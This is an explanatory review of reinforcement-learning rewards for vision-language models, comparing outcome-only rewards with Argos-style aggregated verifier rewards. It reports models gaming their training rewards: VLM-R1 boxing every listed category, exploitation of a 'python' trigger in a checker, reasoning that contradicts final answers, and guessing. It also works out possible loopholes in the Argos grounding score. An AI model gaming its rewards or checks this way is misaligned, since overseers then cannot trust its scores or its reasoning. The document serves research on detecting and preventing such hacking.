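# Do Aggregated Dense Verifier Rewards Reduce Reward Hacking in Vision-Language Models, Compared with Outcome-Only Rewards?

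## What are outcome-only rewards, dense verifier rewards and reward hacking?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It can, for example, read a value off a chart or count the cars in a photograph. Developers often finish training a VLM with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The simplest score, an outcome-only reward, depends only on whether the final answer is right. Critics object that this invites reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. They propose checking more than the answer, such as whether the objects mentioned in the reasoning are really in the picture. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue for Argos,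 a system that merges several such checks into one score and that, they report, helps to reduce reward hacking. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly on how hacking is defined.

### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

Most VLMs share a basic design, which *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (GLM-V Team, 2025) describes for its own models. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a small adapter network converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the response. Pre-training on very large collections of images and text gives the model general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses then teaches it a format, usually a stretch of reasoning followed by a marked final answer. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, called the SFT checkpoint, and uses no example responses. The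 model samples several responses to the same question, one or more verifiers score them, and the optimiser adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more probable.

"Better" needs a yardstick. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the yardstick is the group itself. Each response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

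Suppose a model answers "How many cups are on the table?" four times and gets it right twice, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then raises the probability of everything in the two correct responses and lowers the probability of everything in the two wrong ones. Had only one response been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, and the lone success would have had an advantage of +1.73 against −0.58 for each failure. (These figures divide by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by one fewer gives ±0.87 in the even case.)

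If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The formula alone would give zero divided by zero, but implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The question has then used four responses' worth of computation without changing the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. With *k* correct responses out of *G*, the update is the contrast between right and wrong responses multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. The standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when the responses are all right or all wrong.

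Unanimous groups are common. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, a group of *G* responses is unanimous with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, which is 43% for eight responses and a 90% success rate. On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44% for groups of eight. In a pilot run by the GLM-V Team, more than half of the prompts had passed 90% accuracy after 200 training steps. A finer score than right or wrong can separate responses that would otherwise tie, which is a reason to want one even when hacking is not a concern.

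### Verifiers, teacher models and two senses of "dense"

A verifier is any program or model that scores a response during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by how they work. Some compare the final answer with a reference, some execute the response, for example by running code against a test suite, and others are language models that score the text.

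An outcome-only reward depends on the final answer, with at most a small extra term for correct formatting. It can give partial credit. The GLM-V Team scores text recognition by the number of edits needed to turn the output into the true text, and scores drawing boxes around objects by the share of boxes that overlap the true ones sufficiently. Even simple checks require decisions, since "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a sum but different transcriptions. Papers also use the label differently. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "outcome-only" for a reward that scores the structure of the output and favours refusals, which is a much weaker check than comparing the output with the correct answer.

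A teacher model is a separate trained model used as a verifier. For example, an object detector can check whether a cup is where the response places it, and a larger VLM can judge whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. The detector checks grounding, which is how well a response's claims about an image match the image. An aggregated reward combines the scores of several verifiers into a single number. With a plain average, a response that scores 1 for its answer and 0.5 for grounding would receive 0.75.

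Papers call such a reward "dense", meaning that many checks contribute to the score of one response. Training still receives one number per response, after the last word. Confusingly, "dense" also has an older meaning, a reward with a score at each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* explains how the two differ in GRPO. With a single reward at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. With a reward at each step, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised rewards of +1, −0.5 and +0.2, their tokens get advantages of +0.7, −0.3 and +0.2, so training encourages the first and third steps and discourages the second.

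A reward that combines many checks on the whole response does not show which sentence is wrong. If a response locates nine objects correctly and invents a tenth, a high total reinforces the invention along with everything else. The grounding check lowers the total a little, which over many groups should favour responses with fewer inventions. Tan and colleagues state that their reward is not step-by-step, since they compute it at the end of the entire response. Their claim about hacking therefore concerns many checks on one response, and evidence about step-by-step rewards bears on it only indirectly. Other papers use "dense" more loosely. For example, *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) contrasts a "dense grounding reward" with "sparse response-level rewards" and then adds the two into one total for each response.

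### What counts as reward hacking

A definition of reward hacking needs both the training reward, which the model is trained to increase, and an oracle, a better measure of true quality that is not used in training. Reward hacking occurs when the model's behaviour raises the training reward without a matching rise in the oracle. In one experiment by Yao and colleagues, a small VLM trained on chart questions with a reward for format alone showed a 4.7-fold gain in reward but only a 1.1-fold gain in accuracy.

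*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a stricter definition for the closely related term overoptimization, as a regime in which a higher training reward strictly lowers the true one. The standard demonstration is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which trained language models against small reward models and used a larger one as the oracle. The oracle's score rose at first, then fell while training continued to raise the smaller model's score. The broader definition is more useful here because it also covers a model whose true quality stalls without falling while its reward keeps climbing.

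An early case from vision-language training shows how reward hacking works. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, to draw labelled boxes around objects named in a prompt. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard object-detection score averaged over object categories. Each prompt named the categories present in the image and a few that were absent, but the standard scoring software ignores any category that does not occur in the image. The model therefore lost reward for missing an object that was present, but not for drawing a box for an absent category. It increasingly predicted every category on the list, and its outputs grew much longer and filled up with duplicate boxes.

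For the test, Shen and colleagues used images from COCO, a common detection dataset, and asked for all 80 of its categories each time. They also trained a version with a corrected reward, which they multiplied by the ratio of true boxes to predicted boxes, capped at 1. A model that predicted twenty boxes for five objects would then receive only a quarter of the original reward.

| Training reward | mAP on COCO | Precision | Recall |
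|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| AP50 (a more lenient variant of mAP) | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| mAP with penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

Training on the unrepaired reward made the model worse. Precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) fell by about ten points, and recall (the share of true objects found) did not improve, so the model was not finding more objects by predicting extra boxes. The repair turned a loss into a gain of almost seven points of mAP. It was a single arithmetic rule aimed at a known exploit, with no teacher model. The case therefore shows that a better reward can stop a hack, but it gives no reason to think that adding more checks would do so in general.

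### Three things that look like hacking

Random verifier errors don't teach a model to exploit the verifier, because no behaviour makes them more likely. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A language model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. By contrast, when a checker had a systematic flaw that rewarded wrong answers whenever the trigger "python" appeared, accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. Random errors can still do harm, and another model in the flipping experiments collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, but this isn't reward hacking because the model didn't exploit the faulty signal.

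Noise can also make the oracle score lag behind the reward, which resembles hacking on a graph. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of measured score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in true score, so the oracle score rises more slowly but keeps rising. An oracle score that levels off or falls while the reward climbs suggests a cause other than this simple kind of noise.

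A model can also lose a skill that the reward never measured. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that prolonged training of VLMs on real images can erode grounding while gains on benchmarks persist. If the answers are still right, the model earned the reward legitimately, and grounding declined because the reward did nothing to maintain it. The loss counts as reward hacking only if it raises the reward. For example, a model is hacking if it stops using the image because guessing from the question alone scores better, but not if its descriptions merely become less careful. A plot of grounding accuracy against training steps would look much the same in both cases. This is the hardest of the three distinctions to draw in practice, and the argument over aggregated rewards depends heavily on it.

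Training can also fail to produce any real improvement without the model exploiting the reward. Often the training reward stays flat, for instance because most groups are unanimous. Poor data can have a similar effect on test scores. When Shen and colleagues trained their detector on COCO's own images, apparently with the penalty for surplus boxes in place, it scored 12.6, again below the starting model's 14.2. They suspect that COCO's one-word labels were too simple to teach much. A low test score after training is therefore weak evidence of hacking unless someone also shows that the training reward rose and identifies the behaviour that raised it.

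### Reading the test scores

Researchers test models on in-domain data, which resemble the questions used in reinforcement learning, and on out-of-domain data, which come from other sources or pose other tasks. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues trained models to locate an object from a short description of its appearance or position. The in-domain tests used more descriptions of this kind. The out-of-domain test, LISA-Grounding, required some knowledge of the world, such as recognising which player in a football picture is the goalkeeper. After 600 steps, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 90.6% on the main in-domain test, compared with 88.7% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The gap was wider on the out-of-domain test, at 63.1% compared with 54.8%.

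Out-of-domain tests can expose shortcuts that work only on the training questions. But a model can also do poorly on these tests when it has properly learned its training tasks and transfers little of that skill to others. What counts as out-of-domain also depends on the stage of training. *DeepSeekMath* applies the label to every benchmark except the two that supplied its reinforcement-learning questions, even though the earlier supervised stage had drawn on a wider range of material.

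Finally, a test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives its standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion of correct answers and *n* is the number of independent questions. A model that gets 60% of 1,500 questions right has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,500), or about 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±2.5 points. For the difference between two such models, treated as independent, the interval widens to about ±3.5 points. Comparing the models question by question narrows it, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. These intervals don't include variation between training runs. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds can produce different results, and measuring that variation requires repeated training.

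## What goes wrong when only the final answer is rewarded, and is the reward to blame?

Outcome-only training usually raises benchmark scores, so critics need more than accuracy to argue against it. They point to models that improve without learning from the images, models that get worse at finding things in an image, and models whose reasoning contradicts their answers. A richer reward might fix these problems, but so might training tasks that require the model to use the image.

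### Improving without seeing the images

*Same Reward, Different Skills* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams, with a reward that checked only the final answer. One version trained with the real diagrams, one with captions in their place, one with no images, and one with a plain gray canvas in place of every diagram. After 100 steps, all versions took the same 601-question test. The starting model scored 0.175 on this test with the diagrams and 0.068 without them. The gains below are averages over three runs.

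| Shown with the training questions | Gain with real diagrams at test | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain with no image at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +0.238 | 1 | +0.036 |
| Captions | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.037 |
| Nothing | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.044 |
| Gray canvases | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.032 |

Training on gray canvases gave about half the benefit of training on real diagrams, and the researchers call such improvements blind gains. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, real diagrams added 149 correct answers and gray canvases added 116, or 0.78 times as many (95% interval 0.64 to 0.92). That comparison used a single run per condition.

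Some of this could be due to formatting, since the starting model often gave no answer that the marking software could extract. But on the 497 questions where it did, the gray-canvas version still achieved 51% of the real-diagram gain.

The last column shows that most of the blind-trained models' gain disappears without the diagrams, so they did not learn to ignore images. Presumably they got better at geometry, arithmetic or committing to an answer, and combined this with their existing ability to read diagrams. A researcher who checks only whether the trained model needs the image at test time will find that it does, and may wrongly conclude that training improved its ability to read diagrams.

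In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found blind gains in physics as well. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 problems that another model had judged to need their images, and in one version blacked out every image. Their test presents each problem in four forms, from text alone to a single picture containing everything. Training with the images raised accuracy from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text-only form and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the all-picture form. Training with black images raised them slightly more, to 20.9% and 13.0%.

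The gap between the two forms widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with images and to 7.9 after training without them. If training had improved the reading of diagrams, the gap should have narrowed. The widening is weak evidence on its own, because both scores rose by more than two thirds and the ratio between them hardly changed. Still, there is no sign that training with images made the model rely less on text.

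Training without images may raise scores because thousands of problems share phrasing, formulas, answer options and typical answers, even if a single problem can't be answered without its picture. Xiang and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting question text during blind training. On MathVerse, a visual mathematics benchmark, the largest blind gain fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost nothing with all of it deleted.

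### Testing with pairs of images

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting whether a model looked. *Same Reward, Different Skills* measures how much of a model's accuracy survives without the image, after subtracting what chance would give:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, this ratio is (0.394 − 0.260)/(0.465 − 0.260), or about two thirds. On BLINK, a benchmark that focuses on perception, it is only 0.27.

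Pairs of images give a stricter test. The two images in a pair differ in one fact, the question stays the same, and the model scores only if it answers correctly for both. With *C* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* and *b* standing for the two images of pair *j*:

pair accuracy = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *C*ⱼₐ × *C*ⱼᵦ

Suppose that the lowest of eight labelled points, K8, lies at (−1, −1) in one image and at (6, −1) in the other. The question is: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" A model that ignores the image and answers deterministically must give the same answer both times, because its input is identical. If it always says −1, it gets half of the individual questions right, but its pair accuracy is zero. A model that guessed at random could get both right at most a quarter of the time, and it could reach that rate only if it never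 guessed anything but the two correct answers.

The test works as intended on models from other developers. Without images, Gemma-3 keeps about three quarters of its accuracy on free-form questions from ViRL39K, a mixed collection of visual questions, and InternVL3-9B keeps about half. Both score zero on the pairs when the images are removed.

The researchers built 600 pairs that test grounding by naming a point in a plot and asking for its coordinate. In another 300 pairs, they marked the target's position so that the model only had to read off a value. After 100 steps of Geometry3K training, the 3B models trained with real diagrams had improved by 0.143 at reading marked values, and those trained with gray canvases had improved by 0.138. Their scores for finding named points changed by only +0.018 and −0.028, respectively. Even training with real diagrams did little to improve the models'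 ability to find the right place to read.

### Losing grounding in longer training

The same researchers also trained the 3B model for 400 steps, always with real diagrams and with a reward for correct answers and format. This time they trained the vision encoder too.

| Step | Geometry accuracy, run 1 | Pair accuracy, run 1 | Geometry accuracy, run 2 | Pair accuracy, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
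| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

Over the full 400 steps, geometry accuracy more than doubled while pair accuracy on the named points fell below its starting level, an effect the researchers call grounding corrosion. The losses are modest, with 95% intervals of 0.017 to 0.082 in the first run and 0.005 to 0.078 in the second. A pair accuracy of 0.41 means the models were still using the image, since they would otherwise have scored zero.

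Geometry accuracy peaked at step 200 and then fell too. Both skills declined in the second half of training, which fits general over-training at least as well as it fits one skill improving at the other's expense. The experiment also doesn't isolate a cause, because the researchers changed four things at once from the 100-step runs: the length of training, the treatment of the vision encoder, the filtering of the questions and the implementation of the reward. In the 7B model, 100 steps on real diagrams improved pair accuracy by 0.035.

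The runs made mostly the same mistakes. Three gray-canvas runs each lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the starting model had solved, and 39 of these were the same pairs in all three. Within the lost pairs, all three runs got the same 40 individual images wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common wrong answer was 1 when the correct answer was −1. Models trained on real diagrams made many of the same mistakes, so the gray canvases did not cause them. One possible explanation is that geometry problems, which often ask for lengths and angles, teach models to prefer positive numbers.

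### Changing the tasks and keeping the reward

To teach grounding without changing the reward, the researchers wrote tasks whose answers depend on the image and which the starting model sometimes gets right, so that GRPO has correct and incorrect responses to compare. They used coordinate scenes like the one with K8. Half of the 2,880 training prompts described a point only by its relation to the others and asked for a coordinate, so the model had to find the point before reading its position. The researchers call this skill discovery. The other half asked which labelled point fitted the description.

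Before training, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without showing it the image. Only 133 of the 46,080 responses (0.3%) were correct. They used the ordinary reward, half for a correct answer and half for correct format. It scored each response separately and gave no bonus for getting both images of a pair right.

The training scenes contained 8 or 12 points, and the main test scenes contained 20. On 200 test questions, discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 by step 30 and to 0.875 by step 100. A run with a different random seed reached 0.895. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the language model must have learned to use the same visual features better.

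When tested with gray canvases, the trained model got none of the 200 questions right, which confirms that it was using the images. To find out whether it had also learned from the images, the researchers trained one version on gray canvases and another on the real images plus captions written by a larger VLM that had not seen the questions. The starting model could answer 58% of the 8-point questions and 44.5% of the 12-point ones from the captions alone. The table gives averages over three seeds after 30 steps, with real images and no captions at test.

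| Training input | Correctness score in training at step 30 | Discovery accuracy | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.97–0.99 | 0.748 | +0.323 |
| Gray canvases | 0.02–0.05 | 0.395 | −0.030 |
| Real images with captions | 0.97–0.99 | 0.545 | +0.120 |

The gray-canvas result is less informative than it looks, because those models almost never earned the reward for a correct answer and so had little to learn from. The caption version avoids this problem. It was trained on the same images and with the same reward as the version without captions, yet it improved by little more than a third as much. Supplying the captions at test raised its accuracy to at most 0.655, so their absence does not explain the shortfall. It began with a higher success rate than the version without captions (52–57% against 29–34%), so it may have run out of useful comparisons sooner. But the simplest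 explanation is that the models used the captions as an easier route to the reward.

The new skill carried over to the 600 named-point pairs, where accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.948 after 100 steps. It carried over much less to reading marked values and tables in other visual formats, where changes were at most 0.053. Training on a second constructed collection with three question templates improved the reading of marked values but not grounding, so a purpose-built task does not always teach the intended skill.

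Training on coordinate scenes alone for 30 steps also lowered accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions from 0.509 to 0.419. Training on a mixture of one third coordinate scenes and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this drop, with an accuracy of 0.519, and still achieved more than 80% of the gain in discovery.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

An outcome-only reward also gives full credit when a model reaches the right answer in spite of its reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a response that derives X = −11 and then states the expected answer, 10.

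To measure how often this happens, they used a language model as a judge to extract the reasoning's conclusion and the stated answer from each response and compare them. The inconsistency rate is the share of responses in which the two differ. They subtract the share of responses that are correct but inconsistent from accuracy to get what they call reliability-conditioned accuracy, or reliable accuracy for short.

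The judge can wrongly flag a response when the options' meanings appear only in the image, or when the model corrects itself late. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports that a manual check of a similar judge on 100 predictions found recall above 85% and precision above 90%. The judge also does not see the image, so it counts reasoning that misdescribes the picture as consistent if that reasoning leads to the stated answer.

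Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL questions with an outcome-only reward and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The inconsistency rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Reliable accuracy peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4%. By the end, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than the starting model's, but the share of correct but inconsistent responses had risen by 4.5 points, so the share of reliable answers barely increased.

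Others have found the same problem. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model on spatial questions with a reward for accuracy and format. They found contradictions in 26.1% of its responses and inaccuracies in more than a quarter of the visual claims in its reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that consistency fell during training while accuracy rose.

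Jia and colleagues then tried three additions to the reward. One was a process reward model, which marks each reasoning step as right or wrong and averages the marks. Another was a language model that gives each response a quality score between 0 and 1. For the third, the same language model compares all the correct responses to a question and ranks them, with ties allowed. If a response beats *b* of the *K* correct responses and ties with *c* others, its score is:

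*s* = (*b* + *c*/2) / (*K* − 1)

Training adds this score, minus the average score of the correct responses, to the usual reward of 1. If a group has four correct responses, with one ranked first, two tied in the middle and one last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong responses still get 0, however well argued.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Correct but inconsistent (%) | Reliable accuracy (%) |
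|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Outcome only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Plus process reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Plus separate quality scores | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Plus ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Ranking raised reliable accuracy by 7.3 points over the outcome-only reward. Its 2.3-point advantage in plain accuracy is less certain, because with 2,500 test questions the 95% interval for a difference between two independent models is about ±2.8 points. Ranking also gave steadier rewards than separate scoring. When the researchers scored the same responses four times, the average variance in rewards was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scoring. A more detailed reward is not always better, since the process reward model held inconsistency down but lost nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

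### Is the reward too poor, or are the tasks too easy to shortcut?

The ranking experiment is the best evidence for blaming the reward, because changing the reward while keeping the same questions made contradictions rarer. But the training questions matter too. Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on two datasets. Inconsistency on the visual benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4% after training on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, but rose to 8.2% in the matching run on ViRL. They caution that the two datasets differ in more than the presence of images. The 8.2% is also far below the 19% in their main experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for outcome-only training on ViRL.

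For grounding, the evidence points more to the tasks than to the reward. The caption experiment kept the reward and the images the same, and the models learned much less when they could read the answer instead of looking for it. Results from interactive tasks also support this. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a sparse reward for completing the task in four simulated environments, including a grid with holes to avoid. Accuracy on separate questions about the scenes, such as how many holes there were, rose by up to about 11 points. Supervised fine-tuning on expert examples did not improve it.

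They also trained small classifiers to extract the answers from the model's internal activations. In the grid environment, classifiers using the vision encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% accurate throughout training, while those using a middle layer of the language model improved from 80.6% to 91.7%. This agrees with the coordinate experiments, in which a model with a frozen vision encoder learned to find its targets. However, the comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, not blind training, so some of the improvement may not have come from the images.

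Xiang and colleagues instead attribute their blind gains to the outcome-only reward, which does not distinguish answers based on the image from answers based on text. The two diagnoses are compatible, because an outcome-only reward encourages using the image only to the extent that doing so makes a correct answer more likely. If a model gets 60% of questions right when it uses the image and 55% when it does not, using the image raises the average reward per response by just 0.05. Redesigning the tasks lowers the 55%, while a grounding verifier leaves it unchanged and adds a separate reward for using the image.

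The more practical remedy depends on the images. A program that draws coordinate plots can move a point and compute the new answer, but photographs are much harder to alter this way. Verifiers can score responses to existing photographs, so they are worth having even if the tasks are the underlying problem. None of these experiments compared a grounding verifier with redesigned tasks or combined the two.

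### Which of these failures are reward hacking?

Blind gains mostly do not fit the definition of reward hacking, because accuracy on new questions with real images, which the reward was meant to measure, rose along with the reward. Part of the gain could still come from exploiting cues such as answer options, which test questions often share with training questions.

Grounding corrosion seems to happen because grounding is not rewarded. Nothing in the experiment suggests that misreading a point's position helps a model earn reward on geometry problems. A grounding check might well prevent the loss, but it would do so by rewarding the skill, not by closing a loophole. The same applies to the decline in grounding that Tan and colleagues report under an outcome-only reward, unless the decline itself helped to earn reward.

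Whether the caption version counts as reward hacking depends on the aim of training. If the aim was to teach the model to look, the model hacked the reward, because it earned nearly all of it while discovery accuracy reached only 0.545. Reading the caption was legitimate if the aim was correct answers.

Reasoning that contradicts a correct answer best fits the definition of reward hacking, if the reward is supposed to encourage sound reasoning. Jia and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, the model reasons to one result, then switches to a different option or guesses the nearest one. Training favours guessing because a guess sometimes earns the reward, while admitting failure never does. After outcome-only training, 20.4% of multiple-choice responses were inconsistent. About a third of these were correct, somewhat more than the quarter expected from random guessing among four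 options. The wrong guesses earn no reward, but they are part of the same strategy. On open-ended questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, 14.7% of responses were inconsistent and about a fifth of those were correct, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

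## How are the scores of several verifiers combined into one reward?

When several verifiers score the same response, the designers must decide how to reward it if the verifiers disagree. For example, the answer may be right while the reasoning gives the wrong locations for objects. Tan and colleagues' system, Argos, rewards good grounding and reasoning only when the answer is correct.

### How Argos scores a response

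Argos relies on responses whose reasoning attaches coordinates to the objects it mentions, such as a jeep at pixel (408, 179), so Tan and colleagues fine-tune the model on examples of this style before reinforcement learning. A parser then extracts the points and their labels, any time segments, the reasoning and the final answer. A text-matching pattern is enough for images, but for videos the language model GPT-4o reads the reasoning and lists the points, the descriptions of single frames and the descriptions of longer events.

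Next, a language model chooses from six scoring functions for the response. Two score grounding (one for natural images and video, one for charts, diagrams and screenshots), three score the answer and one scores the quality of the reasoning. By default the model picks one grounding function and one answer function, and it can add the reasoning function where the rationale matters. Its input includes both the question and the response, so it could in principle choose different functions for two responses to the same question. GRPO would then compare scores that don't measure the same thing.

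To check a point in a photograph, an object detector takes the label and draws a box around the matching object. A segmentation model then traces the object's outline within the box, and the point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 if it doesn't. Microsoft's *Argos*, the company's own account of the system, names Grounding DINO as the detector and SAM-2 as the segmentation model. The detector may not work well on charts or maps, so for these a pointing model locates the object instead. The grounding score *g* is the average over the *N* points in the response:

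*g* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

For videos, a larger VLM, GLM-4.5V, also scores each description of a frame or event 1 if the frames support it and 0 if they don't. Argos averages the scores within each category (points, frames and events) and then averages the categories, so a single event can count as much as a dozen points.

The reasoning score *q* is the probability that a larger teacher model assigns to the response's final answer, given the question, the image and the response's reasoning. If the reasoning derives −11 but the final answer is 10, *q* should be low, so this check targets the contradictions that Jia and colleagues measured. But if the teacher can solve the question from the image by itself, it may assign the right answer a high probability regardless of the reasoning, and *q* is then a poor measure of the reasoning.

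Finally, the answer score *a* is 1 or 0. Yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and exact counts require an exact match. For open-ended text, a language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. For measurements and other continuous quantities, Argos accepts a relative error of up to 5%:

|answer − true value| / max(|true value|, 1) ≤ 0.05

If the true value is 50, an answer of 52 passes and 53 fails. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by very small numbers, but it makes the check lenient for fractions. If the true value is 0.02, an answer of 0.07 passes, although it is more than three times the true value.

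### The gated formula

Argos combines the three scores as follows, where τ is the threshold of the gate:

*R* = *a*, if *a* < τ

*R* = (*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*g* + *w*₃*q*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃), if *a* ≥ τ

Tan and colleagues set τ, *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 1 and *w*₃ to 0.1. A wrong response therefore gets 0, and a correct one gets (1 + *g* + 0.1*q*)/2.1, which lies between 0.476 and 1. They added the gate to stop noisy teachers from pulling the model away from correct answers. With the same weights and no gate, a wrong response with perfect grounding and reasoning scores would get 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, which is more than a correct response would get with a grounding score of 0 and a reasoning score of 0.6.

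Suppose a model answers a question about a photograph four times, twice correctly. One correct response places three of its four points on the right objects and has a reasoning score of 0.8, so its reward is (1 + 0.75 + 0.08)/2.1 = 0.871. The other correct response places none of its points correctly and has a reasoning score of 0.6.

| Response | Argos reward | Argos advantage | Outcome-only advantage |
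|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 of 4 points grounded | 0.871 | +1.43 | +1 |
| Correct, no points grounded | 0.505 | +0.44 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.94 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.94 | −1 |

The ungrounded response still has a positive advantage, so training raises its probability, though less than that of the grounded response. Microsoft describes Argos as rewarding the model when its references match the input and its reasoning fits what it observes, but under the formula a correct answer earns almost half of the maximum reward even if neither condition is met.

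When all four responses in a group are correct, however, and only three are grounded, each grounded response gets an advantage of +0.58 and the ungrounded one gets −1.73. An outcome-only reward would give all four an advantage of zero. Argos therefore encourages grounding most strongly on questions that the model already answers reliably. When every response is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing, even if the responses differ greatly in grounding.

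Noise in the teachers' scores can also affect training when every response in a group is correct. Suppose four correct responses all have perfect grounding scores, and their reasoning scores are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. Their rewards differ by less than 0.0005, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is similarly small. Ignoring the small constant in the denominator, the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. The low weight on reasoning limits the teacher's influence only when another part of the reward varies within the group.

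### What the grounding score leaves open

The grounding score averages over only the points the model chooses to name. Consider a photograph of ten cups and two responses that both give the correct count. One marks all ten cups but misplaces one point, so its grounding score is 0.9. The other marks one obvious cup and guesses the rest of the count, so its grounding score is 1. If both have a reasoning score of 0.8, the more thorough response receives a reward of 0.943 and the other receives 0.990. The reasoning score could reverse this order only if it were a full point lower for the less thorough response, and a full point is the score's entire range.

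In object-detection terms, the score measures precision and ignores recall. Shen and colleagues found roughly the opposite flaw in their detection reward, which penalised missed objects but not boxes for absent categories. A response could also score well by guessing where large objects are or by naming the same object several times. If an object fills 60% of the image, a point placed at random in the image has a 60% chance of passing. If a response names no points, the average is zero divided by zero, and Tan and colleagues don't give a rule for that case.

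These shortcuts are inferences from the formula, and no one observed them in Argos. The gate also limits the damage, because the shortcuts add no reward unless the answer is correct. The more likely harm is that the reasoning mentions fewer and easier objects while the grounding score stays high. Tracking the number and size of the objects mentioned in each response could reveal this during training. For counting questions, a simple fix would be to compare the number of distinct objects located with the number in the answer.

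### Weighted sums and separate normalisation

The simplest alternative to a gate is a weighted sum, in which each term counts regardless of the others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that when language models are trained on text with such sums and one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often maximises that objective whatever the weights. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, which is how the Argos gate treats grounding and reasoning.

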